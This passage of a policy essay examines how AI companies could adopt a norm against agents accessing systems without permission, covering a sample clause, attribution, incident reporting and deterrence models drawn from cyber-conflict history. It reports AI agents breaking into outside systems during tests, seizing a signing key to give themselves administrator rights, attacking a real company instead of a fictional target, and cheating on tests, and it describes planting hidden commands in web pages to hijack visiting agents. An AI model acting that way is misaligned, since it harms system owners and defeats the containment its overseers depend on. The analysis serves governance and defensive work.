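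Some laws of war already forbid acts regardless of intent. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that defends a military network and learns that attackers tend to leave the Red Cross alone. Without its operators' knowledge, it starts to disguise the network as a Red Cross system. On the article's initial reading of the law, this would be a violation even though nobody intended or foresaw it, because the ban on misusing protected emblems is absolute. The separate offence of perfidy, harming an enemy by betraying their trust, does require an intent to deceive.

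The third approach is to forbid agents from entering a system, or copying or changing anything there, without the owner's permission. The American export exception of 2022 works this way. Bratus and colleagues also took this approach when they proposed an alternative to the Wassenaar definition. Their version would have controlled software that sends data out of a computer without "informed permission" from a user or administrator.

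This approach's main strength is that it separates the two columns of the table above better than the others do. A hired tester and a burglar may use the same tool, and both may say they meant no harm, but only the tester can show that the owner agreed. It is also easier to establish whether an owner agreed than what an agent was trying to do.

Permission is hard to define. Hardly anyone asks before opening a web page, so the rule has to treat some permission as implied. Bratus and colleagues needed about a page to explain why their definition would not catch online shops, advertising and phone apps. The owner of a service and its customer may also disagree about whether the customer can send an agent, as in Amazon's case against Perplexity. And an owner can shut out a competitor by refusing permission. These problems are serious, but they affect fewer cases than the problems with rules based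 on tools or intent, so permission is the best basis for a rule. The penalty can then depend on the act's effect, since reading one file is less serious than wiping a server.

### A sample clause

The following clause is illustrative. No company or government has adopted it.

> **Sample clause**
>
> 1. An AI agent that a signatory runs, or that someone else runs on its behalf, must not access a computer system, directly or through another person's computer, without the system owner's permission.
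> 2. This applies whether or not anyone instructed the agent to gain access, and whatever the purpose.
> 3. An owner permits ordinary use of anything it opens to the public, unless it has told the signatory to keep its agents out.
> 4. A signatory that has reason to believe its agent has broken this rule must stop the agent at once and tell the system's owner within 72 hours.

Paragraph 1 mentions agents that others run because an outside firm built most of the tests that went wrong in 2026. It mentions other people's computers because of the ruling that Perplexity had not itself accessed Amazon's computers. The clause avoids the word "knowingly", which weakened the UN norm on the use of a state's territory. It has no exception for government-approved operations, so a drafter who wants American companies to sign may have to add the narrow exception described above.

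The deadline in paragraph 4 is demanding but realistic. Anthropic told two of its victims three days after it found the intrusions, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. But in the Medicare case, OpenAI sent an email at least 29 days after its security team recorded the incident.

A company could object that the clause punishes it for something it took every reasonable step to prevent. That is true, and it is a drawback of leaving out intent. A court or regulator could reduce the penalty for a company that had been careful, but the victim should still hear about the intrusion.

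#### Five acts under the clause

Suppose a laboratory's agent scans a rival's public servers to see what software they run. The rule allows this if the agent only reads what the servers show any visitor. The agent breaks the rule if it guesses a password, or if it scans after the rival has told the laboratory to stop. The phrase "ordinary use" leaves some doubt about very heavy scanning, which can slow a service down, so a drafter might want to set a limit.

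The clause clearly forbids an agent with a harmless research task from breaking into a government statistics portal to get data it needs that are not public, even if nobody asked for a break-in. It also forbids an agent from attacking a real company when people ordered it to attack a fictional one, so nobody has to decide whether that attack counts as an ordered act.

The clause doesn't forbid most distillation, in which a laboratory trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. A laboratory that pays for an ordinary account has the owner's permission to use the service. The owner objects to the training, which the clause doesn't address. If the owner has shut the laboratory out and the laboratory's agents return under false names, they break paragraph 1. But the clause covers only AI agents, and the laboratory could instead use a simple script to send millions of prepared questions.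 Companies that want to stop distillation need a separate rule about the use of outputs, and they would first have to agree on how much learning from a competitor's product is acceptable.

A shopping agent breaks the rule if it uses a shop that has refused it, even when the customer has an account there and wants the agent to use it. This result is clear but may be unfair, because a dominant shop could turn away every assistant except its own. A drafter who worries about this could let the customer's permission count if the agent identifies itself, but owners would then have to accept visitors they don't want. Paragraph 3 would also give robots.txt some force, because a line that named a signatory's agent would count as telling the signatory to keep that agent out.

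Finally, a company's agent might hide a command in a page on the company's own website, telling any rival's agent that reads it to hand over its user's data. The clause probably doesn't cover this, because the rival's agent came to the page and nobody entered the rival's system. Another sentence could forbid making another company's agent act against its operator's instructions. It would need careful wording, because websites have good reasons to give visiting agents directions, such as which form to fill in.

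### How far dual use carries over

If a rule depends on what a tool can do or what its user intended, dual use is at least as great an obstacle for agents as it was for hacking tools. A rule against access without permission mostly avoids this problem for plain break-ins. States could have written such a rule, but it would have outlawed their own spying. AI companies share that political obstacle only when they hack for a government.

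Distillation and unwelcome shopping agents are harder to write rules for because the companies disagree about what should be allowed. Better wording can make that disagreement clear, but somebody still has to decide whether a company may train on the outputs of a rival's model or block a customer's shopping agent.

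## Establishing whose agent did it

Nobody can enforce the sample clause without knowing which company ran the agent that broke it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face could describe the break-in at its servers in some detail, but it did not know which model had carried it out or who had been running it. Attribution was once among the most discussed problems in the study of cyber conflict, because a government that expects to stay anonymous has little to fear from breaking a norm. The record of the last decade suggests that anonymity only partly explains why cyber norms failed.

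### Three layers of attribution

To blame a state for a cyber operation, investigators have to identify the machine that sent the commands, the people who operated it, and the government that sponsored them. For an AI agent's actions, they have to identify the model that chose them, the operator that ran the agent, and the company accountable for what it did.

| Layer | Useful evidence | Why it can mislead |
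|---|---|---|
| State: machine | Network addresses, server records | Attackers work through other people's computers |
| State: operator | Reused code, working hours, careless mistakes | Others can copy code and habits |
| State: sponsor | Intercepted orders, payments, choice of targets | The best sources are secret |
| Agent: model | The provider's records of requests | One attack can use several models, and an open-weight model may leave no such records |
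| Agent: operator | Accounts, payments, credentials, logs | Accounts may be stolen or resold |
| Agent: responsible company | Contracts, instructions, staff messages | Contractors and customers may share control |

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) explain that uncertainty tends to grow as an investigation moves from technical questions to political ones. An examiner can often establish how an intruder got in, but has to infer the motive. They also treat attribution as a matter of degree, rather than seeing a case as either solved or unsolved. Investigators' confidence depends partly on how much effort they make, and they usually make more when the damage is greater. A company that has lost nothing obvious may improve its defences and never look for the culprit. That could easily happen after a small intrusion by an agent, such as the one into Australia's Medicare portal.

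Knowing which model an agent uses matters least for the sample clause, which binds the company that runs the agent or has someone run it. If a victim learned that an intruder was using Claude, it could ask Anthropic for records, but the operator could be any of Anthropic's customers. Attackers also use more than one model at a time. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study how to detect hostile agents, cite a break-in at Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude. In such a case, each provider sees only the requests sent to its own models.

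The operator may not have given the order. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to misuse a group of agents that had email accounts and control of their own machines. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were vulnerable to strangers posing as the owner. If a stranger hijacked a company's agent, the company would still have broken the sample clause, because paragraph 2 applies regardless of who gave the order. But the company would have a good argument for a lower penalty.

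### Why it took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya

NotPetya began to spread on 27 June 2017. Within three days the security company ESET had linked it to a group that had attacked Ukraine before, and on 1 July Ukraine's security service accused Russia. The *Washington Post* later reported that the CIA had reached the same conclusion by November. The British and American governments did not officially blame Russia until 15 February 2018.

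Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for the NotPetya attacks, its highest level of assessment, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Foreign Office minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, later defined that phrase as a probability of at least 95 percent in *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*. But Britain did not publish the intelligence behind its judgement. On the day of the accusation, the Russian embassy replied that the claim was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018).

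To protect their sources, governments often leave themselves open to this reply. Delay adds to the problem, as the political scientist Florian Egloff notes in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*. By the time a government is ready to speak, many people will have settled on their own explanation.

Consequences took longer still. The White House promised "international consequences" (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*). In March 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Russian intelligence agencies and officials, partly over NotPetya. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military officers, but Russia has not handed any of them over.

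Governments acted faster after the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers hid malware in updates to a program that many American agencies used to manage their networks. Investigators discovered the intrusion in early December 2020. On 15 April 2021 the United States and Britain blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and the United States announced sanctions. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined the accusation within a day, according to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. Russia again denied involvement.

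*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) lists political statements, technical reports, criminal charges and sanctions as ways for states to make an accusation. The proof needed varies, since a prosecutor has to set out facts that could stand up in court, while a minister can simply announce a conclusion. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) finds that states have become better at identifying attackers, and treats the decision to name them publicly as a separate problem.

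This record probably makes attribution look easier than it is, because it includes only cases that someone solved and chose to publish. Egloff points out that victims often keep intrusions secret, and that security companies, most of them Western, rarely expose Western operations. Nobody knows how many intrusions remain unattributed. But in the published cases, governments usually had a good idea who was responsible long before they could prove it to anyone else or do much about it.

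### How the Hugging Face culprit came to light

Hugging Face had more evidence than most victims, and it suggested that the intruder's software was based on a security research tool. But the company could not tell whether the model was a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight one that had none.

Tracing the machines would have led first to a bystander. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, one agent operated from a customer's application that it had taken over on Modal. Agents also exchanged commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site.

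When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, it didn't know that it had the rest of the evidence. Two days later, its security team received an alert about agents misbehaving on OpenAI's network. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier, and at first nobody connected the two.

While following up the alert, OpenAI's staff found an account at an outside storage service that the agents had been using. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files there and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its intruder. Hugging Face also said it had come across the same storage account, and the name of one of OpenAI's servers, in its own investigation.

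Hugging Face's own records therefore contained a clue that pointed to OpenAI. It isn't clear whether anyone there had recognized the server's name before OpenAI called. The name alone would have been weak evidence, since an intruder can pass through a company's server without working for that company. The matching credentials were much stronger evidence, but finding the match required records from both companies.

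Luck played a part as well. If no agents had set off an alarm on OpenAI's own network, the company might not have investigated. The Record questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not analysed its logs with an open-weight model.

When the evidence comes mainly from the culprit, the culprit also has a lot of control over how the incident is described. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which gave readers little idea of how indirect the discovery had been. The fuller account came five weeks later. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack, but not the warning of 27 June or the week before OpenAI came forward.

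### Whether a company would admit a deliberate attack

OpenAI had good reasons to admit responsibility. Hugging Face had gone to the police and held evidence that might eventually have exposed OpenAI. OpenAI could also truthfully say that nobody had meant to attack anyone, and Hugging Face's chief executive agreed.

A company that ordered such an attack would have no innocent explanation, and its managers could face prison. It would also have time to prepare to hide its role, for example by running an open-weight model on servers rented by a contractor and deleting the logs afterwards. Accidents leave better evidence because nobody plans in advance to hide them.

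The distillation campaigns are the closest thing to a test, and the three laboratories that Anthropic accused did not respond. Anthropic could still name them because the requests had gone through its own service, where it could study the accounts, but the victim of a break-in cannot observe the intruder this way.

A deliberate attack is harder to hide than an accident because people at the company know about it. An engineer may refuse to take part and then talk to a journalist, and a court can order the company to produce managers' messages. Companies also have weaker means of keeping staff quiet than governments, which can threaten leakers with secrecy laws. This makes exposure more likely in the long run, but a rule that needs an answer within days or weeks can't depend on it.

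Companies may become less willing to admit even accidents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. The lawsuit may be justified, but a company that discovers a similar accident next year will have a stronger reason to keep quiet, unless staying quiet would hurt it more than disclosure.

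### How much a clue is worth

Without an admission, a victim has to infer from clues who ran the agent. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's servers, and each of five rivals, A to E, has a 20 percent chance of having run it. Investigators then find software that A's agents often use. The chance of finding it would be 80 percent if A ran the agent and 20 percent if another rival did. These numbers are invented, but the method is standard.

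There are two ways the clue could have come about:

- A did it and left the clue: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
- Another company did it and the clue turned up anyway: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

The two are equally likely, so the probability that A did it rises to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.16), or 50 percent. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 80 percent.

Now suppose that the culprit could also be an outsider running an open-weight model. The outsider starts with a 50 percent probability of being responsible, and each company with 10 percent. The first clue now raises A's probability to only 31 percent (0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18)), and the second raises it to 64 percent.

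| Evidence | Chance that A did it, five companies only | Chance that A did it, with an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| One clue | 50% | 31% |
| Two clues | 80% | 64% |
| Three clues | 94% | 88% |
| Four clues | 98% | 97% |
| One clue, and B to E prove their innocence | 100% | 44% |

Reaching the 95 percent that British officials mean by "almost certainly" takes four clues. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not, and two clues would meet that standard in either column. Judges do not decide cases by arithmetic, but someone drafting a rule with a financial penalty could reasonably require less proof than a government wants before it accuses another state of an attack.

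In the last row, the other four companies have cleared themselves with their logs. If the five companies are the only suspects, that leaves A. But if an outsider could also be responsible, the probability that A's agent did it stays below 50%, because the outsider has signed nothing and will not hand over any logs.

The figures also assume that the clues are independent and genuine. Two clues that come from the same borrowed software count as little more than one. A rival could also imitate A. If that raised the probability of finding the first clue when A was innocent from 0.2 to 0.6, the clue would raise the probability that A was responsible from 20 percent to only 25 percent.

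A record like the matching credentials is far more useful. If the chance of such a match were 80 percent for the guilty company and 0.1 percent for anyone else, a single match would raise the probability that A was responsible to about 99 percent, with or without an outsider among the suspects. Such evidence is usually on the culprit's own computers, so most proposed remedies are meant to create it elsewhere or make the culprit hand it over.

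### Signed identities and registration

A signed agent identity is a credential an operator attaches to its agent's traffic and that a website can check mathematically, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would apply these credentials first to agents that deal with critical infrastructure, where there is almost no data on agents' activity. They want governments to agree on compatible standards before companies settle on incompatible ones.

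Some of the technology is already in use. Blycha and colleagues mention the main protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, as well as commercial products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. The US standards agency, NIST, began work on agent identity in February 2026. But Blycha and colleagues argue that today's systems can establish only that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, not who is legally responsible for it.

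An intruder can leave out the credential, so signed identities would help only if websites turned away agents without one, but an agent using an ordinary browser can pass for a person. Credentials can also be stolen or forged. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained the signing key of one of the company's internal systems and used it to give themselves administrator rights. An agent with a rival's key could frame the rival, and investigators who trusted the signature would be worse off than if there were no signature.

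Registration would address the legal gap. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identity that a register might establish. "Thin" identity ties each of an agent's actions to a human or company behind it, much as banks must know their customers. "Thick" identity separates one agent from another, which is hard when agents copy themselves, merge and disappear. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people, whose every legal act would carry a digital certificate.

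Thin identity is enough for a rule between companies, because the penalty falls on the company. Arbel and colleagues also want thick identity, because owners cannot fully control their agents and the law may need to give the agents themselves a reason to behave. Their proposal is much more ambitious than the sample clause.

Both kinds of register are still proposals, and Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough. Even a compulsory register would mostly list companies that intend to obey the law. An operator with an open-weight model could stay off it or register through a shell company. Registration is more useful for accidents, because a victim that finds a registered agent in its systems immediately knows whom to contact.

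### Logs and shared findings

Logs have already proved useful in the Hugging Face case and in Anthropic's search of its own records. AI companies have commercial and technical reasons to keep logs anyway, so logging has advanced further in practice than identities or registers.

The operator controls the logs, however, and can lose or delete them. Drafters could discourage deletion by including a presumption against any signatory that cannot produce its logs for the period in question. Signatories could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with an outsider. The fingerprint would not reveal the logs' contents, but anyone could later use it to check whether the company had altered them. Neither measure would help if a company secretly ran an agent on someone else's servers.

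Companies could also pool what they know. On 4 August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 technology organizations led by the chip maker NVIDIA proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Members would report incidents and near misses confidentially, promptly notify any affected organization, and analyse the causes together. No single company would control the findings.

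SAFE was only a draft when the alliance announced it, and its purpose is learning, not blame or enforcement. That may persuade companies to report accidents they would otherwise hide, including near misses, which are especially valuable because outsiders almost never hear of them. But a victim could not easily use a confidential report to prove a case, and a company that had attacked a rival on purpose would not file one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a different exchange that would suit attribution better, though nobody has set it up yet. Model providers and cloud companies would combine their signals about hostile agents, which could reveal an attack spread across several of them.

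### Legal duties to report incidents

Lawmakers have begun to require reports, though mainly with disasters in mind.

| Law | Deadline | Main events covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model files; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
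| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Events much like California's |

A voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed adds a five-day deadline to the EU's rule for serious cybersecurity breaches. Without the code, a break-in that injured nobody and broke nothing important could fall outside all three laws. The EU's duty may also not cover a model that a company never releases, such as the one that did most of the work in July.

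Companies send the reports to officials, and none of the three laws requires them to tell the victim, so paragraph 4 of the sample clause adds that requirement. California also keeps the reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymous summaries. The reporting duties apply only if the company learns of an incident, so a company that never searches its logs may have nothing to report.

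*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require large developers to report a short list of serious events, but only when these happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". That gap would matter more here, because most of the known intrusions of 2026, including the one at Hugging Face, happened during tests. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its sponsors may not have foreseen the problem.

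### How far the attribution problem carries over

Accidents should be easier to attribute between AI companies than they were between states. The company responsible usually has detailed records and an innocent explanation, and a reporting duty can give it a reason to come forward quickly. If it refuses, a court can order it to hand over its logs and can question its staff. NotPetya's victims had no such way to get evidence from the Russian military.

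That power is much weaker across borders. An American laboratory that suspected a Chinese one would face roughly the problem Britain faced in attributing NotPetya, with fewer intelligence resources. A deliberate attack by an open-weight model running on rented servers would be at least as hard to trace as a state's operation, because the suspects would include anyone able to run the model.

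## Making it pay to keep the rule

A government or company that expects to be caught may still break a rule if the breach is worth more than the penalty. For states, the benefits of cyber operations often outweighed the penalties.

### Why cheating paid for states

The state that carried out an operation kept the gains and usually got them quickly, while any damage to a norm harmed everyone who relied on it. The penalties were small by comparison. American prosecutors charged Chinese hackers several times between 2014 and 2018, but Goldsmith and Williams (*The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, 2018) point out that such charges rarely lead to a trial. The charges embarrass the accused and keep them from travelling. Goldsmith and Williams contrast these penalties with "untold billions of dollars" in commercial benefits for China.

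Since April 2015, the United States had been able to impose a stronger penalty on foreign hackers, economic sanctions, and it had used them against Iran, North Korea and Russia. By the end of 2018 it still had not used them against China for commercial theft. The Trump administration considered doing so that December, but the treasury secretary reportedly blocked the sanctions because he feared they would derail trade talks. Beijing could also have retaliated against American companies that depend on the Chinese market. Enforcers struggle to make a threat convincing when carrying it out would hurt them too, as browser makers found with Symantec.

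Penalties also came late. When prosecutors charged six Russian officers in October 2020, the attacks were on average about three years old, according to CSIS's *Games States Play in Cyberspace*. The article suggests that a long delay may even favour bigger operations, because a state that will lose its hackers to an indictment anyway has reason to use them more first. This is only a thought experiment, and the article also quotes James Lewis, who says the Russian government hates indictments and warns its hackers about foreign travel. So the charges had some effect, but evidently not enough to deter the government.

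The worst conduct did not always bring the heaviest penalty. Breaking Defense compares two operations that came to light within a few months of each other. In the SolarWinds case, Russia entered only a small part of the networks it could have reached. In the other, China broke into every server it could and left them open to other attackers, but the United States penalized Russia more.

States also doubted that others would match their restraint. The United States justified its more active 2018 strategy by pointing to continuous Chinese and Russian campaigns. Depp, in *In Cyberspace, Actions—Not Words—Define Norms*, expects other states to build up their own forces in response. Distrust is harder to document as a motive than the money, because a government that cheats out of distrust behaves much like one that always meant to cheat.

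### When keeping a rule pays

A simple condition brings these reasons together. Suppose a party can gain *g* by breaking a rule, and others will identify it with probability *p*. If they do, it pays a penalty *F* and loses *V*, the value of the cooperation that would otherwise have continued. Its two choices are worth:

- Keep the rule: V
- Break the rule: g + (1 − p)V − pF

Keeping the rule is better if V is greater than g + (1 − p)V − pF, which simplifies to:

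**g < p(F + V)**

If g is 10, F is 5 and V is 20, the party keeps the rule only if p is more than 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4. The penalty alone would not deter the party even if identification were certain, because 5 is less than 10. Most of the deterrence comes from the cooperation it would lose.

Now suppose the breach gains the company 10 a month and runs for three months before anyone exposes it. The total gain is 30, which is more than 25, so even certain identification would not deter it. In this case, investigators who always find the culprit but take three months are a weaker deterrent than investigators who find it half the time within a month.

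| Change to the example | Chance of identification needed |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The penalty doubles to 10 | 33% |
| The breach runs for two months | 80% |
| The breach runs for three months | Even 100% is not enough |
| Cooperation has a 50% chance of collapsing anyway | 67% |
| Cooperation has a 90% chance of collapsing anyway | Even 100% is not enough |

The last two rows show how distrust can cause the cheating that parties fear. A party that expects the agreement to collapse has less to lose by breaking it. If every party expects it to collapse, they all have a reason to cheat, even if they would all prefer an agreement that held.

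The condition ignores the fact that some people obey rules because they think it right, and nobody can measure V precisely. The condition also assumes that a breach would end the cooperation, but victims may prefer to forgive because they would lose by ending it too. Hugging Face and OpenAI stayed on good terms after July, which was probably sensible for both. But a company that expects to be forgiven can leave V out of its calculation.

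### When there are several suspects

The condition treats *p* as fixed. But *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that when there are several suspects, each one's chance of getting caught depends on how the others behave.

In their model, several potential attackers face one defender. At most one of them has an opportunity to attack at a time, and it does so if the benefit outweighs the added risk of retaliation. The defender sees an imperfect clue about whether anyone attacked and who it was. It wants to punish the guilty party but is worse off if it punishes an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough about who attacked.

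If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and the others less. The others can then attack at less risk, so they attack more too. Baliga and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics. American officials said Russian military intelligence used North Korean network addresses to attack the opening ceremony. North Korea was useful cover because it was already notorious for hacking.

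In the model, better detection can also make things worse. In one example, Israel or Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who did it. At first Iran misses a third of the attacks from each country. It then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones all look like Saudi attacks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | 33% | 0% |
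| Chance that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| Iran retaliates | Yes, for both | Never |
| Israel attacks when it can | 80% of the time | Always |
| Saudi Arabia attacks when it can | 50% of the time | Always |

Iran stops retaliating for attacks that look Saudi because they may now be Israeli, so Saudi Arabia attacks more often. Some of these Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran also becomes less sure who is behind attacks that look Israeli and stops retaliating altogether.

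A clue that identifies the attacker with certainty can also lead to more attacks. Suppose the United States learns to recognize a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but investigators can find it after only some North Korean attacks. Incidents without the code now look less likely to be North Korean, so the United States retaliates less often after them. With the paper's numbers, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25 to 33 percent.

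Signed agent identities could have the same effect. If every signatory's agents normally carried a credential, an agent without one would look like an outsider's, so a signatory could disguise its own agent by leaving the credential off. A drafter could reduce this risk by treating a missing credential as neutral evidence, or at least not as proof that the agent belonged to an outsider.

In the model, it always helps to reduce false alarms, or to detect more attacks without making the culprits harder to tell apart. The defender also does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. The best policy may call for less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous, so it is not harsher in every case. It also concentrates on the attackers that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan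 that Works* that a focus on China and Russia tempts other adversaries. A group of AI laboratories that watched only its least trusted member would make the same mistake.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, and the historical cases only illustrate them. The model assumes that attackers know how good the defender's detection is, and that a defender sure of the culprit would want to retaliate. The American government's treatment of China shows that the second assumption can be false.

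### When blaming the culprit is worthwhile

The victim usually has to accuse someone before anyone can impose a penalty, and it may choose not to. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to introduce a model of when blame makes sense.

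In their "blame game", an attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. A vulnerable attacker loses something if the victim accuses it, perhaps because it depends on the goodwill of others or because the victim can strike back. A victim that accuses an invulnerable attacker only draws attention to its own weakness. The victim may not know which kind it faces, so it has to weigh three things:

- B is what it gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker.
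- C is what it loses by blaming an invulnerable one.
- n is the cost of staying silent, such as public criticism.

The victim should accuse the attacker if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (C − n) ÷ (B + C). With invented values of 6 for B, 10 for C and 2 for n, the threshold is 8 ÷ 16, or 50 percent. If public anger raises n to 6, the threshold falls to 25 percent. Edwards and colleagues think such pressure helps explain why the United States accused Russia of hacking the Democratic Party in 2016, even though President Obama doubted that shaming would have any effect.

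In this model, an attacker that is not vulnerable always attacks, even if the victim gets better at attribution or there is less to gain. Only a vulnerable attacker will hold back when an attack would gain it less or blame would harm it more. Peace between two parties is therefore stable only if both are vulnerable. Better attribution can still help if both sides have it, but if only one does, the other may expect to be attacked and strike first.

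Most large AI companies are vulnerable to blame from other companies in their own country, where they share courts, investors and customers. They may be much less vulnerable to blame from a foreign rival. When Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation, it had little legitimate business in China to withdraw. The accusation still fits the model, because Anthropic could use the accusation to argue for export controls whether or not the laboratories were vulnerable.

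An accident or an attack by a third party can also end cooperation between two parties that would otherwise have kept the peace. The victim blames its rival, and the rival may then attack deliberately. This is a bigger danger for AI companies than it was for states, because most known intrusions by the companies' agents look like accidents. The 72-hour deadline in the sample clause could help, because a victim that hears from the operator quickly has less reason to assume the intrusion was deliberate.

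### Limits that nobody negotiated

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) argue in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* that rival states already restrain each other without an agreement. They adapt an idea from Herman Kahn, an American theorist of nuclear war, who observed that enemies in a limited war learn through experience which moves the other side will tolerate. They argue that states that constantly hack each other have likewise come to accept a limit, and avoid operations whose effects would amount to an armed attack. These states are still working out which operations below that limit are acceptable.

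Rivals can have reason to keep a rule without trusting each other. *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (Fischerkeller, 2018) draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that enemies share an interest in avoiding panic and unintended war. Schelling thought they might reach an understanding more easily if they openly admitted their distrust.

The record gives this view some support. *Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace* (Mazarr, Frederick and colleagues, 2022) notes that no major cyber power had launched widespread destructive attacks on another, although all of them acted with considerable impunity. One possible reason is that the victim might respond with missiles, a far larger *F* than an indictment.

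But conduct below the ceiling seems to have got worse. Depp thinks states' actions have established a norm of frequent, escalating operations. He quotes Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who compare two decades of growing aggression to "a ratchet, not a pendulum". Each operation that goes unpunished sets a new baseline for the next one. Fischerkeller and Harknett themselves worry that some states will try to make very disruptive operations seem normal, that misunderstandings will cause escalation, and that a state in lasting decline will have a reason to break the limits. They were also arguing for a more active American strategy, and tacit bargaining helped to justify it.

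Companies reach unspoken understandings too. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) describes how competitors can keep prices up by watching and matching each other, without an express agreement. Anthropic's trading agents did something similar when they matched one another's prices using a public list.

Unlike prices, however, most intrusions are hidden. AI companies could probably develop tacit limits on things they can all observe, such as how heavily their agents query a competitor's service, but they would find it much harder to develop them for secret access to a competitor's files. Any limit they reached might also suit them better than anyone else. For example, companies that all distil each other's models might come to tolerate the practice without anyone outside having a say.

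### What an AI company gains by cheating

When an agent breaks into a system unasked, its operator usually hasn't decided to break the rule. The decision that matters is how much the company spends beforehand on containment, which means keeping agents inside the systems they are supposed to use. Companies do this with sealed test environments, monitoring and staff who can stop a test. Defection here means spending too little on containment, and *g* is the money and time saved.

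Lost time may well be the larger part of the burden of keeping the rule. If OpenAI had stopped its test after the warning of 27 June, it would have delayed its own work, and other companies would have received most of the benefit. Goldsmith and Williams observed in 2018 that American firms generally lacked the incentive to invest enough in protecting even their own trade secrets. The incentive is presumably weaker when the secrets belong to someone else.

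Companies also have to keep improving containment as agents become more capable. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack, told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they have the same motives. She wants companies to develop models that are not motivated to cheat on tests, and she wants common rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". Uniform enforcement would also matter for incentives, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

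Carelessness is harder to deter than a deliberate attack because it often does no harm. Suppose good containment costs 10 and cuts the chance of an intrusion from 30 percent to 10 percent, victims always identify the company, and F + V is still 25. Containment then saves the company an expected 0.2 × 25, or 5, so the company does better to skip it. F + V would have to exceed 50 to make containment worthwhile. If identification is certain, an F + V of 10 is enough to deter a deliberate attack worth just under 10.

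A drafter could raise the penalty for intrusions, or penalize weak containment before anything goes wrong. But higher penalties can also give a company that discovers an accidental intrusion more reason to conceal it. If outsiders have a one in five chance of finding out, the company is better off reporting only if the penalty for a concealed intrusion is more than five times the penalty for a reported one.

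For a deliberate act, *g* is the value of a rival's data or model. A laboratory that copied a competitor's best unreleased model could save months of research and a great deal of computing. It could not fully give back that gain, because its engineers would remember what they had learned. The gain from distillation instead grows over time, because each day of access brings more training data. The effectiveness of a rule against it would therefore depend heavily on how fast the victim noticed and cut off the accounts. Better security also reduces *g* directly, whether or not anyone identifies the thief.

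### What continued cooperation is worth

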